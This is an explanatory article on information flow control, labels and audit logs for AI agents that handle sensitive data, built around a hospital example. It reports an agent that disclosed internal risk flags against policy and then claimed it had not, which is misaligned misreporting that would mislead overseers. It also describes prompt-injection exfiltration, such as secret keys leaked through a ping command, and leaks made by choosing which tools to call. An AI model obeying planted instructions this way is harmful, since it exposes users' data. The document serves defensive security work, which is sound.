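# Information flow control and audit logs for verifying how AI agents handle sensitive data

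## What happens to data after an AI agent has read it

Information flow control (IFC) is a computer security method that governs where data may go as well as who may open it. An IFC system labels each item of data, passes the label on to anything derived from that item, and blocks any movement the label doesn't allow. The idea dates from the 1970s, when it was used for military secrecy levels. In 2015, researchers at the universities of Cambridge and Otago proposed it for cloud services and paired it with a log of every attempted movement, so that data owners could check afterwards where their data had gone. Controlling where data goes is harder with AI agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses the next action, such as opening a file or sending a message. The model rewrites what it reads, so data often leaves in a different form.

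For example, a doctor named Ada, whose hospital runs such an agent, might have it read three documents: the medical record of her patient Bob, which only she and Bob may read; a referral letter, which she and a specialist named Chen may read; and a public web page about Bob's condition, which anyone could have written. Ada then asks the agent to email Chen a summary. A useful summary will very probably draw on the medical record, which Chen may not read.

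Hospitals already use agents. Bettelheim (2026), in *Health care's emerging risk*, reported a survey of 250 health security and AI officials in which 28% said their organisation had agents in production and another 44% said theirs was piloting or testing them. 72% said that staff were deploying AI tools or agents without formal IT approval. The survey was for Imprivata, a digital security company that stands to gain from alarm about these risks.

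### The agent loop

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe the loop that turns it into an agent. In Ada's case it runs like this:

1. The program around the model puts Ada's request into the context, a running transcript that begins with the developer's standing instructions.
2. The program sends the whole context to the model, along with a description of each available tool. This is a model query.
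3. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, for example to open Bob's record.
4. The program decides whether to carry out the request. If it does, it appends the tool result, here the text of the record, to the context.
5. The program sends the longer context back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model returns a final answer.

The program resends everything to the model on each round. If the agent opens Bob's record and then searches the web, the record is already part of the input when the model writes the search terms. Those terms can carry Bob's diagnosis to a third party's server before anyone has mentioned an email. Costa and colleagues point out that even a search of the public web may have effects that outsiders can see, such as an entry in a site's visitor statistics.

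Measurements suggest that this happens often. *AgentLeak* (2026), a benchmark for systems of several cooperating agents, found that agents passed unfiltered sensitive data to external tools in 62% to 86% of scenarios, depending on the model. In more than 65% of scenarios, sensitive data leaked through tool inputs or system logs but did not appear in the answer shown to the user. A survey, *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), traces leakage to every stage of an agent's work, including database queries, stored memory and messages to other agents. Checking only the email to Chen would miss leaks through most of these routes.

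Step 4 matters most for what follows because the model can only request an action, and ordinary software carries it out. A check placed between the request and the action therefore does not depend on the model behaving well.

### Why permission to open a file is not enough

Suppose the hospital's access rules work perfectly. The record system confirms that the agent is acting for Ada, who may read Bob's record, and opens it. The letter passes the same test. The mail server confirms that Ada may write to Chen. All three decisions are correct, but Chen still receives parts of a record Chen has no right to read, because no check connects the text of the email to the file it came from.

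Pasquier, Singh and colleagues (2015) write in *CamFlow*, the Cambridge and Otago proposal, that conventional access control acts at fixed checkpoints, after which there is "no subsequent control over where data flows". *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, the University of California San Diego and elsewhere, compares access control to a gate that allows or denies access but does not affect how the data is used later.

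Stricter gates do not help much. If the hospital keeps the record from the agent, the agent cannot answer Ada's questions about Bob. If the hospital forbids email, the agent cannot write to Chen at all, even about the letter. The hospital needs a rule that lets the agent use the record to answer Ada and lets it write to Chen, but stops it from using material from the record when it writes to Chen. Encryption does not solve the problem either, because the agent needs the readable text to do its work, and encryption does not limit what happens to that text after it is decrypted.

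Flow control attaches the rule to the data. A summary drawn from both the record and the letter may go only to people who may read both, which here means only Ada. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an engineering post about prototypes for the company's agent products, describes a very similar case. A user, Alex, asks an agent to deal with unanswered email. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who may not see the figures yet, has written to ask about them. Once the agent has read both emails, the system will not let it reply to Marco on its own. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the system would allow the reply. The check depends on what the agent has read, not on what the reply says, so it would also block a harmless reply to Marco, a drawback that recurs throughout the subject.

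### The CamFlow proposal

Pasquier and colleagues wrote about cloud computing, where a few large providers run the machines and many smaller companies run applications on them. Customers had contracts governing how their data was handled but, according to the proposal, no way to verify that a provider was following them. When a leak was discovered, it was often impossible to tell whether a person had broken confidentiality or a program had a bug.

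CamFlow addresses this in two ways. First, it enforces restrictions on data throughout the system. Every file, process, message and database entry carries tags, and the operating system and messaging software compare these tags each time data passes from one to another. In one of the paper's examples, a hospital sends a patient called Bob home with monitoring devices. His readings carry the tags "medical" and "bob", and a cloud service can receive them only if it carries both tags too. From then on, the service is subject to the restrictions on Bob's data. Only a component with a specific privilege, such as an approved anonymiser that turns patient records into research data, can remove a tag.

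The second part is the log, in which CamFlow can record every attempted flow, whether permitted or refused. This record can serve as evidence of compliance, because an auditor can check a legal requirement by searching it. For example, if medical data may enter a research database only after a consent check and anonymisation, the auditor looks for any route from the medical data to the database that bypasses either step. A follow-up, *Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture* (2017), describes auditors who subscribe to the record as the system produces it and test such rules continuously.

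The design is attractive because the data owner does not have to trust the application. The layer beneath it checks where data goes, so even a buggy or malicious application cannot send Bob's data to the wrong place. The owner still has to trust that layer and the cloud provider that runs it. Pasquier and colleagues also concede that their system does not close covert channels (ways of signalling through side effects such as timing), and that it can confirm that data went through an anonymiser but not that the anonymiser was effective.

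In CamFlow's demonstration, a doctor has to close one patient's session and open another for the next patient. Each session runs in its own labelled compartment, so bugs in the application cannot mix the two patients' data. This design is harder to apply to agents, because a request like Ada's requires mixing data. The agent reads three sources with different rules into one context and writes a single text from all of them, and nobody can yet say exactly which parts of the output depend on which source.

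### Three threats

Data in Ada's hospital can end up where it shouldn't because an outsider plants instructions, a person or program makes a mistake, or the system's operator is dishonest. A safeguard against one of these may not protect against another.

The outsider's method is prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads makes it follow someone else's instructions. The author of the web page might include a line, invisible to human visitors, that directs any AI assistant to copy the patient's file to an outside address. The attack works because the model receives Ada's request and the page's text as one stream of words, with no dependable boundary between instructions and data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a real case involving Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Many commands that could send data to unknown servers needed a human's approval, but "ping",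 which tests whether a machine is reachable, did not. An instruction hidden in a code file could make the agent read secret keys and then ping an address whose name contained them, which delivered the keys to the attacker. The agent was allowed to open the file and to run the command, and the harm came from data flowing from one to the other.

Developers also train models to ignore planted instructions. The position paper accepts that this can substantially reduce successful attacks, but conjectures that persistent attackers will always find a way past defences that rely on the model alone. To protect against them, the hospital needs a rule that holds for any text the page might contain, which a good average score on known attacks doesn't guarantee.

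AI agents can leak sensitive data by mistake, even when no one is attacking them. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports how the Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes tested three models on 12 routine office tasks, with each institute running every model ten times per task. Between 15% and 58.3% of runs were both fully correct and fully safe, depending on the model, the set of tasks and the institute. Some work was correct but unsafe. On a task that involved writing public help articles from internal records, one model met every criterion for correctness but only 58.3% of those for safety. The percentages are rough because models played the users, a model did the grading, and the two institutes got different scores on the same tasks.

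In one run from that evaluation, an agent handling a refund noted in its reasoning that company policy forbade telling the customer about internal risk flags. It then sent the customer a message that listed the flags, and afterwards reported that it had not revealed them. An agent's own account of its actions therefore cannot serve as the audit log.

People also make mistakes around these systems. *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, 2025) describes a doctor who left a hospital in 2023 and installed an AI notetaker on a personal device the following year. The hospital had never removed the doctor from a recurring meeting invitation, and the notetaker joined the meeting through the doctor's calendar, recorded a discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to the participants. In 2026, Johns Hopkins notified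 3,182 patients after a worker uploaded patient data to an unapproved AI tool (Diaz, 2026, *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data to unapproved AI*). Flow rules work only on systems that enforce them, so they could have stopped the upload if it had started from a machine that enforced labels, but they can't stop an outside program from recording a conversation.

As a rule of thumb, Microsoft's post says that anything an agent can do in response to a user's prompt can also result from a model's mistake or an injected instruction. This is a reason to check an agent's actions regardless of their cause. However, a sample policy in the same post, for messages to a Teams channel, allows any message that the agent composes after reading only trusted material, whoever belongs to the channel. This policy stops an injection from triggering a disclosure, but it doesn't stop the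 agent from disclosing sensitive data by mistake. In Ada's case, a rule about untrusted web pages deals with the planted instruction, but only a rule about Bob's record prevents a summary that reveals too much.

A dishonest operator is harder to deal with, because whoever runs the agent usually also runs the checks and keeps the log. Suppose Bob suspects that Chen has seen his record, and the hospital produces a log with no such email in it. Bob cannot tell whether the log has been edited. Figuera's central complaint about current monitoring tools, in *Notarized Agents* (2026), is that the party being monitored writes the record and can omit, alter or invent entries. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) also distinguishes tools that help a cooperative operator find faults from records that would stand up in a dispute with an operator who has reason to alter them. One possible reason is the risk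 of a fine. The Ontario hospital, which reported its own breach, now warns staff in training that a breach may bring the organisation fines of up to $1,000,000.

Better blocking rules would not help here, because the operator can switch them off. Figuera assumes an adversary who controls the agent, the machine it runs on, the network path and all the operator's own records. Against such an adversary, evidence has to come from a source the operator does not control. Figuera proposes that the service that receives the data, such as Chen's mail provider, sign a receipt for it.

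### What can be prevented, and what can be shown afterwards

Which movements of data a system can prevent is a separate question from what it can show afterwards about the movements that took place. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a case close to Ada's. A company's agent reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it, and the next day the recipient reports that the email disclosed too much. By then it is too late to prevent the disclosure, and the company can only try to establish what happened, whether it broke a rule and who was responsible. Nian and colleagues argue that most deployed agent systems cannot answer these questions with confidence.

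A log of only successful actions is not enough for an audit. Nian and colleagues imagine that a policy check blocked the agent's first version of the email, and that the agent then changed the wording and got a human's approval. An auditor who sees only the email that went out cannot tell whether the agent followed the rule from the start or found a way around it. CamFlow logs refused flows as well as permitted ones, which supplies part of the missing history. The auditor also cannot determine from the log whether the agent complied if the policy requires approval before sending and the log has no field for approvals.

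In the Ontario breach, the hospital had no such record to answer the second question, so it had to write to the 65 people on the recipient list and ask them to delete the email. Fifty-three replied that they had deleted it or never received it. The other 12 appeared to have left the hospital. The hospital had also told the former doctor to ask the notetaker's vendor to delete the recording, but the doctor did not respond. More than a year after the meeting, the commissioner's office was therefore still recommending that the hospital make the request itself.

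## Labels, flow rules and the guarantees they can support

A computer must be able to compare and combine labels to enforce a rule such as "a summary may go only to people who may read everything it draws on". Denning worked out the mathematics for this in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), and both CamFlow and Microsoft's work on agents build on it.

### Ordering and combining labels

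Denning gives every file, variable and user a security class, or label, and writes A → B when information in class A may flow into class B. In the simplest case there are two classes, public and secret, and data may flow from public to secret but not back. A label can also be a set of properties, such as medical, financial and criminal. Data may then flow only to a place whose label includes all the data's properties. A file labelled {medical, financial} can receive medical data, but a file labelled {medical} cannot receive a mixture of medical and financial data.

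The arrow has to be transitive, meaning that if A may flow into B, and B into C, then A may flow into C. Otherwise a program could get around a ban on copying data from A to C by copying it to B first. Transitivity also makes enforcement practical because no sequence of permitted steps adds up to a forbidden flow, so a system can check each step on its own.

Data computed from several inputs gets the join of their labels. The join of A and B, written A ⊔ B, is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. Denning justifies each half of this definition with a small program. The first program adds a and b. If the sum could go somewhere that a could not, anyone could run the program with b = 0 to copy a there, so the join must be at least as restrictive as each input's label. The second program multiplies a and b. If both inputs may flow into some class, a program could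 copy them there and multiply the copies, so banning the product from that class would protect nothing. The join therefore doesn't need to be more restrictive than any class that both inputs may flow into.

A set of inputs may therefore all flow to a destination exactly when the join of their labels may flow there. So a system can keep one label for a text drawn from fifty documents and compare it with the destination's label once, when the text is about to leave. A lattice is an ordered set of labels in which every pair has a join and a greatest lower bound.

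The join does not depend on how a program combines its inputs. For example, h − h is always zero and reveals nothing about h, but it still gets h's label. Treating every input as something that may have affected the result makes joins safe, but it also causes over-tainting, the build-up of restrictive labels on harmless data.

### Readers and writers in Ada's case

For documents with named readers, Costa and colleagues use the set of authorised readers as the confidentiality label. A smaller set is more restrictive, so the join is the intersection. The readers of a text drawn from both of Ada's hospital documents are

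{Bob, Ada} ∩ {Ada, Chen} = {Ada}

Chen is not in the result, so the system refuses to email the summary to Chen.

An integrity label lists everyone who may have influenced the data. The join of two integrity labels is their union, because anyone who could write to either source may have influenced a text drawn from both. If only Ada can write to the two hospital documents, the labels combine as follows.

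| Text | Who may read it | Who may have influenced it |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's medical record | Bob, Ada | Ada |
| Referral letter | Ada, Chen | Ada |
| Web page | everyone | anyone |
| Summary of the record and the letter | Ada | Ada |
| Summary of all three | Ada | anyone |

Adding the web page does not change who may read the summary, since the page is open to everyone. It does change the integrity label from trusted to untrusted, because the summary may now contain an instruction planted by a stranger. Under a rule that sensitive actions must rest on trusted data, the agent could act on the summary made without the web page but not on the one that includes it.

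A system that tracks both properties pairs the two labels, and data may flow only if both halves of the pair allow it. These pairs form the product of two lattices. The smallest useful product has four labels, combining public or secret with trusted or untrusted. The record is secret and trusted, the web page is public and untrusted, and the join of their labels is secret and untrusted, the most restrictive of the four.

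### Tags and privileges in CamFlow

CamFlow expresses the same ideas with sets of tags. Each process or file A has a secrecy label S(A) and an integrity label I(A), and A may send data to B if and only if

S(A) ⊆ S(B) and I(B) ⊆ I(A)

The receiver must hold every secrecy tag that the sender holds, and the sender must hold every integrity tag that the receiver demands. If the medical record has the secrecy tag "bob-record" and the letter has "referral", a summary of the two has both tags. Chen's mailbox has only "referral", so sending the summary there would violate the first condition. Each additional secrecy tag shrinks the audience, which is the opposite of adding a reader to a reader set.

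Pasquier and colleagues illustrate integrity with a home-monitoring service that holds the tag "hospital-issued" and so accepts readings only from devices with that tag. If Ada's agent held the same tag, it could not read the web page, which lacks it, until the agent gave up its own. The monitoring service would then reject anything the agent sent.

A process needs a privilege to change its labels. Any process can create a tag. It then holds the privileges to add and remove that tag, and it can pass those privileges to other processes. Adding a secrecy tag works like a clearance, because it lets the process receive more data. Removing one is declassification, because the output can then go to more places. Adding an integrity tag is endorsement. Ordinary applications normally hold no privileges. A manager program starts them with labels they cannot change, and any process they start inherits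 those labels. In some earlier systems, a process with the right privileges could send data as though it had already changed its label. CamFlow requires an explicit request for each change, to make accidental disclosure less likely.

A hospital running drug trials for two competitors needs a rule that lets a process handle either company's data but never both. The flow rule alone cannot express this, so CamFlow adds a list of conflicting tags. A process's labels and privileges may together include at most one tag from the list, which prevents the process from handling both companies' data, even at different times.

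### Labels that record their owners

Military systems rely on a central authority to decide what is secret and when to lower its classification. Myers and Liskov (1997), in *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control*, designed labels for people who do not trust one another and have no such authority. Each label lists the data's owners and, for each owner, the readers whom that owner accepts. If Bob owns his record and Ada owns the letter, their labels are {Bob: Bob, Ada} and {Ada: Ada, Chen}. The join keeps both policies:

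{Bob: Bob, Ada; Ada: Ada, Chen}

Only Ada appears in both lists, so she is the only effective reader, as before. But the longer label also shows that only Bob's policy excludes Chen. A program acting with Bob's authority can add Chen to Bob's list, and the summary may then go to Chen. Ada can change only her own list, so she cannot release the summary without Bob.

Myers and Liskov show the benefit with a medical study. Researchers run patient data through a statistics package whose makers want to keep its built-in database private. The result combines both parties' data, so at first only the package may read it. The package then removes its own restriction from the result so that the researchers can read it. If the labels did not keep the owners' policies separate, the package would have to lift the protection on its database before the calculation.

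### Noninterference

Rules about who may read and write data describe a mechanism, and a system can follow them fully and still leak. *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) notes that an implementer could satisfy one famous set of military rules by swapping the meanings of "observe" and "alter". *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) instead defines the result a secure system should achieve. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees.

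Let w be any sequence of commands that users give to the system, and let p(w) be the same sequence with the commands of group G deleted. Write wᵤ for what user u sees after w. Group G does not interfere with group G′ if, for every sequence w and every user u in G′,

wᵤ = p(w)ᵤ

A similar definition applies to a single program with secret and public inputs. Two starting states m₁ and m₂ are low-equivalent, written m₁ =ₗ m₂, if they agree on everything public. The program satisfies noninterference if any two low-equivalent starting states lead to the same public output. For Ada's agent, this would mean that replacing Bob's record with any other would change nothing Chen could see.

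Noninterference is too strict for some ordinary policies, such as the rule that medical data may enter a research database only through an anonymiser. The plain definition requires the database not to depend on the medical data at all, so it forbids even the approved route. Rushby adopts Haigh and Young's revised definition, under which an action on the medical side may affect the database only if the anonymiser acts in between.

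### Explicit secrecy and implicit flows

The following two-line program sends Chen nothing from Bob's record:

```
if bob_is_diabetic then clinic := "North" else clinic := "South"
send clinic to Chen
```

The words "North" and "South" come from the program itself, but anyone who knows the program can infer the diagnosis from the message. This is an implicit flow, in which the choice of action reveals the secret. Noninterference forbids it, because two records that differ only in the diagnosis lead to different messages.

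Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues, in *Explicit Secrecy*, define a property that allows it. Take one run of the program and keep only the assignments and outputs it carried out, leaving out the tests that selected them. Call the result f, and let f(m) be the messages that f sends from starting state m. The program satisfies explicit secrecy if, for the f taken from any run,

f(m₁) = f(m₂) whenever m₁ =ₗ m₂

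If Bob is diabetic, f is "set clinic to North, then send clinic". Those steps send "North" whatever the record contains, and the other branch always sends "South", so the program passes. A program that sent the diagnosis itself would fail.

Schoepe and colleagues show that neither explicit secrecy nor noninterference implies the other, although explicit secrecy is often treated as the weaker property. For example, a program that sends a secret number h if h is zero, and otherwise sends the constant 0, satisfies noninterference because it always sends zero. But it violates explicit secrecy, because its first branch without the test is just "send h". The two properties are equivalent for programs with no branches.

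Costa and colleagues adopt explicit secrecy for agents because they consider noninterference too restrictive. Under noninterference, once an agent had called any tool that might read secret data, the system would essentially have to block every later call that might have a publicly visible effect. After opening Bob's record, Ada's agent could not even send Chen a standard appointment reminder. Explicit secrecy allows the reminder as long as its text and address do not derive from the record, although Chen may learn something from the fact that it was sent.

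A single choice between two clinics reveals only one bit, which fits Costa and colleagues' description of what an observer can learn from an agent's decisions as limited. But a malicious program could leak the whole record by making one such choice for each bit. Schoepe and colleagues warn that ignoring implicit flows is especially risky when the attacker writes the code. An agent under prompt injection is closer to that case than to a benign program with a bug, because the attacker may be able to influence the agent's actions.

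It is hard to catch implicit flows by watching a program run. Denning gives an example from the computer scientist J. S. Fenton, in which a is secret and the monitor raises a variable's label whenever an assignment to it depends on a secret:

```
b := false; c := false
if not a then c := true
if not c then b := true
```

If a is true, the program skips the first assignment, so c remains false and public. The second test then depends only on public data, and the program sets b to true with a public label. If a is false, c becomes true and secret, the program skips the second assignment, and b remains false and public. Either way, b ends up equal to a but labelled public. The monitor misses the leak because skipping an assignment can reveal information without changing any label.

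In Denning's remedy, the compiler examines both branches in advance and inserts the missing label changes. Myers and Liskov also check programs mainly before they run. Both methods need a program text that sets out every branch, and a language model's decisions have no such text.

Refused operations can also leak secrets. Denning describes a program that reads a secret number x and deliberately attempts x forbidden operations. Anyone who can see the record of aborted operations can count them to recover x. A log like CamFlow's, which includes refused flows, would preserve this signal, so the log needs its own confidentiality label.

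### Taint tracking and full information flow control

Taint tracking follows labels from sources to sinks and usually ignores implicit flows. TaintDroid, a well-known example, labels private data on a phone, such as the user's location, and detects when an app tries to send it to a third party over the network. Perl and Ruby have built-in taint tracking, which can also protect integrity, for instance by keeping unchecked user input out of system files.

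Schoepe and colleagues proved that if a simple tracker of this kind allows a run to finish, that run satisfies explicit secrecy. Their tracker gives each newly computed value the join of its inputs' labels and stops the program before it outputs anything secret. The proof covers the core of such a tool and does not rule out bugs in a real product.

Full IFC checks every movement of data and aims for noninterference. Pasquier and colleagues argue that this matters in a large system because, with taint tracking, tainted data may spread through much of the system before reaching a sink where it is checked. That is manageable on a single phone but harder to accept in a cloud shared by many companies. They also argue that the two methods have similar overhead if they intercept the same exchanges of data, contrary to the common view that taint tracking has much less, because most of the overhead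 in both comes from interception.

Full IFC can also stop implicit flows while a program runs, if it labels whole processes instead of individual values. In systems Denning describes, each process has one fixed class, and may read only from classes that can flow into its own and write only to classes that its own can flow into. Its internal branches then make no difference, because everything it writes goes somewhere that may hold all the data it could have read. A process cleared to read Bob's record could not send Chen the name of a clinic, but it also could not send Chen messages unrelated to the record. *We are Family*, by Balliu, Schoepe and Sabelfeld, treats taint tracking and full IFC as two ends of a range, in which a stronger guarantee means permitting less behaviour.

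Costa and colleagues call their approach information-flow control (IFC), but it uses taint tracking with a policy check before each tool call, and the confidentiality property they prove is explicit secrecy. An agent described as using IFC may therefore still reveal a secret through its choice of actions.

### What a label guarantee assumes

Every guarantee of this kind depends on correct initial labels. Myers and Liskov give the example of a shared printer, whose label must name everyone who can pick up the pages. Likewise, if an assistant reads Chen's email, the label on Chen's mailbox has to include the assistant. In the Ontario breach, a label copied from the meeting's invitation list would have named the departed doctor as an authorised reader. Costa and colleagues' system treats the user's own messages as trusted and public by default. If Ada typed Bob's diagnosis into her request,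 the confidentiality check would let the agent send it anywhere unless the hospital had chosen a stricter label for her messages.

The system must also check every route that data can take, a requirement known as complete mediation. Rushby sets out three conditions that a system must meet before its access rules can guarantee noninterference:

- The result of an action depends only on data that the person or program behind it may observe.
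- Any new value that the action writes depends only on that same data.
- The action changes only what that person or program may alter.

A tool with an undeclared side effect can break these conditions even if every visible check works. CamFlow relies on checkpoints built into Linux, and other researchers have verified their placement.

Finally, the trusted computing base must work correctly. Pasquier and colleagues assume that the rest of the operating system's core does not tamper with CamFlow's module. Certain trusted processes, such as those that handle outside connections, can bypass some of the flow rules, so an error in one of them could cause a leak that the rules would otherwise prevent. Even if all these conditions hold, neither CamFlow nor the other models cover covert channels. Denning excludes signals that a process sends by changing the load on the machine, Myers and Liskov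 exclude timing, and Costa and colleagues exclude timing and the length of network packets.

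## Tracking labels through an agent's model queries and tool calls

Costa and colleagues built their approach into a system called FIDES, which adds labels and checks to the agent loop. Ordinary software around the model does the labelling and checking, so an injected instruction can't change a label even if the model follows it.

### How the loop assigns labels

Labels enter the conversation with tool results. When the agent opens Bob's record, the tool returns the text together with the record's label. A tool can label a whole result or each field separately. For example, it might mark the body of an email as untrusted but the mail server's timestamp as trusted.

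The simplest version of the loop keeps one label for the entire conversation, called the context label. Each time a message arrives, the program replaces the context label with the join of the old label and the new message's label. The model's next answer then gets

label(answer) = label(conversation) ⊔ label(tool descriptions)

The tool descriptions come from the developer and count as trusted and public, so they add no restrictions, and in practice the model's answer takes the label of the conversation. This applies even to a one-word answer, because nobody can trace exactly which messages the model drew on. Finer estimates of how much each message influenced the answer could justify looser labels.

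If the answer requests a tool call, the call and all its arguments take the answer's label. The program checks them against a policy before it runs the tool. If the check fails, the program tells the model that it blocked the call, and the model can try something else. If the check succeeds, the tool runs and its result gets

label(result) = label(call) ⊔ labels of the arguments ⊔ labels of the stored data the tool may read

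The result's label includes the call's label because the decision to open something can depend on what the agent has already read. If Bob's record mentions a kidney specialist and the agent therefore opens that specialist's letter, the presence of the letter in the conversation reveals something about the record. Anything the tool may write gets the same label as the result. If the agent saves its summary to a file, the same restrictions apply to the file and to the conversation of any agent that later opens it. This works only if the developer has correctly listed what each tool may read and write.

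### Two rules for tool calls

Costa and colleagues give two basic policies. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) call them "trusted action" and "permitted flow" in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, a follow-up by an overlapping Microsoft team.

Under the trusted-action rule, an agent may take a consequential action, such as sending an email or making a payment, only if the call and its arguments are trusted. Under the permitted-flow rule, the agent may send data only if every recipient is an authorised reader. If S is the set of readers in the data's label and R is the set of recipients, the condition is R ⊆ S.

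The following table applies the rules to an email that Ada's agent wants to send to Chen, depending on what the agent has read.

| What the agent has read | Trusted action only | Permitted flow only | Either rule is enough | Both rules required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Letter and Bob's record | allowed | blocked | allowed | blocked |
| Letter and web page | blocked | allowed | allowed | blocked |
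| All three | blocked | blocked | blocked | blocked |

The trusted-action rule alone stops a line planted in the web page from triggering an email, but it doesn't stop the agent from sending Chen part of Bob's record when no web page is involved. The permitted-flow rule prevents that, but on its own it would still let a planted line make the agent send Chen a false summary of the letter or cancel an appointment, since neither action gives data to someone who may not read it. With both rules, planted text cannot trigger a consequential action, and no email can carry data to someone outside the data's reader set.

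Neither rule guarantees that the summary is accurate. Costa and colleagues treat the agent's reply to its user as inconsequential, so a planted line could still distort what Ada reads.

Kolluri and colleagues require tools that send data out to satisfy only one of the two rules. The reasoning is that if the context is trusted, no attacker can have caused the disclosure, and Costa and colleagues say one can then assume it was intentional. Like Microsoft's sample policy for Teams messages, this approach does not cover honest mistakes. It would let Bob's record go to Chen in the second row of the table, so a hospital worried about such mistakes needs to require permitted flow separately.

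### Ada's request, step by step

Suppose the hospital requires the agent to follow both rules, and Ada's request includes the address of the web page. The agent opens the page first. For simplicity, text counts as trusted if only Ada could have influenced it.

| Step | Who may read the conversation | Trusted? |
|---|---|---|
| Ada makes her request | everyone | yes |
| The agent opens the web page | everyone | no |
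| The agent opens Bob's record | Bob, Ada | no |
| The agent opens the referral letter | Ada | no |
| The model writes a summary and requests an email to Chen | Ada | no |
| The program checks the email and blocks it | Ada | no |

The program allows the two internal reads, even though the conversation is already untrusted, because opening a document has no consequences outside the hospital. The letter's label permits Chen to read it, but the label on the copy in the conversation does not, because the agent requested the letter after reading the record. When the model calls the email tool, the text has the reader set {Ada} and is untrusted. The email fails the permitted-flow rule because Chen is not in that set, and the trusted-action rule because the web page made the text untrusted.

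The order of the steps affects what a policy blocks. If the agent had opened Bob's record first and then searched the web, the search terms would have had the reader set {Bob, Ada}. A policy that treated searches as sending data would have blocked the search, and the agent would not have reached the email.

### What the guarantee covers

Costa and colleagues show that this loop can enforce explicit secrecy. For an agent, this property requires the tool calls from a single run to have the same public effects whatever Bob's record contains. It therefore doesn't cover what an observer could learn from the agent's choice of tools or the order in which it used them. It also doesn't cover timing or message length, so someone who intercepted only encrypted traffic could still notice an unusually long message.

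The definition also keeps the arguments of those calls fixed, because it treats the conversation as part of the program and counts only what the tools store as data. If the model had copied Bob's diagnosis into an email, then under the definition the same email would go out whatever the record contained, so sending it would be allowed. The permitted-flow rule would still block the email because its text carries the record's label, so Bob's protection here comes from the label rules, not the formal property. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) makes the related criticism that explicit secrecy is weakest where data and control are interchangeable. This applies to an agent that reads a document and then decides what to do next.

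The definition also assumes that the model always gives the same answer to the same conversation, but deployed models usually have some randomness. The label checks don't depend on this assumption, because every possible answer gets the full label of the conversation.

### How a choice of tool can reveal a diagnosis

Suppose the hospital gives the agent two tools that take no arguments. One opens a diabetes charity's advice page, and the other opens an epilepsy charity's. Ada asks for advice that fits Bob's condition, so the agent reads his record and opens the diabetes page. The trusted-action rule doesn't apply if the hospital has classed opening a page as harmless. The permitted-flow rule has nothing to check because the call contains no data. But the diabetes charity's server records a visit from the hospital, and anyone who sees that entry and knows Ada was treating Bob at the time can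 guess his diagnosis.

Microsoft suggests a default policy with the same gap. Under this policy, a read-only tool that contacts the outside world may run only when all its arguments are public, and a tool without arguments always meets that condition.

An injected instruction could make the agent repeat such choices. If the agent chose between two such pages each time, an attacker who could see the visits would need 34 of them to learn a ten-digit patient number. With sixteen pages, nine visits would be enough.

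A stricter policy could also check the label on the decision to make a call. The agent then could not visit any outside page after opening Bob's record. This policy would still miss what an observer learns when the agent does not make a call, which is the gap in Fenton's program. Garby and colleagues found the same gap in CaMeL, an agent system (unrelated to CamFlow) in which a model writes a program and an interpreter tracks labels as the program runs. In their example, the program sends an email only if a bank balance exceeds a threshold. CaMeL blocks the email if the balance controls it directly. But the program can instead use the balance to decide whether to change a public variable, and then use that variable to decide whether to send the email. If the program skips the change, the variable keeps its public label and the email goes out.

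Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents in which the label of a decision passes to whatever follows from it. They proved a form of noninterference for every program in the language, including programs that a model writes during a run, and checked the proof by computer. This means that changing a secret does not change the probabilities of what an unauthorised observer can see, although the observer may still learn something when a run fails to finish. The proof treats all data sources as part of the program, so it does not yet model general interaction with outside tools.

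Even with this stronger guarantee, an agent written in LLMbda completed about as many of 16 banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks turned off. It resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs. The agent needed the power to endorse untrusted data because some tasks required it to read a file and act on the contents. Both successful attacks replaced a file of payment instructions that the agent was supposed to follow.

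### When one document restricts everything after it

In the simple loop, the context label can only become more restrictive. Suppose Ada gives up on the summary and, in the same conversation, asks the agent to remind Chen about a meeting on Thursday. Explicit secrecy would allow the reminder, but the program blocks it because the text inherits the conversation's reader set, {Ada}. The program would also stop the agent from booking a room for the meeting, because the conversation contains an untrusted web page. Both requests would work in a new conversation, but the agent would no longer have the documents or Ada's earlier instructions.

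Costa and colleagues measured this over-tainting using GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. They ran no attacks, so every blocked task was legitimate. Turning on the policy checks reduced the simple loop's completion rate from 75% to 37% on office tasks, from 98.8% to 37.5% on banking and from 93.3% to 20% on messaging. Travel barely changed, going from 70% to 73%, because the policy lets many travel tools run in an untrusted conversation as long as no confidential data leaks.

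Part of the loss came from coarse labels. The researchers marked every email body as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used one. Some of the loss would remain even with finer labels, because many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the trusted-action rule is meant to prevent. The full version of FIDES recovers some of the lost tasks by keeping restricted text in variables hidden from the planning model.

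A system can also ask a person to approve a call that fails the check. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email with a ten-item to-do list. Once the agent has read the untrusted email, each item that requires a consequential action needs separate approval. People who receive that many requests may stop reading them, a problem Costa and colleagues call confirmation fatigue.

However, many agents already ask for approval before consequential actions, even when they don't track labels. Kolluri and colleagues argue that it is fairer to compare label trackers with these agents than with an unprotected agent that never asks, which completes more tasks only by accepting the risk. On AgentDojo, a basic label tracker reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without completing fewer tasks, because it asked only when a call failed the policy check.

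### Where labels get lost

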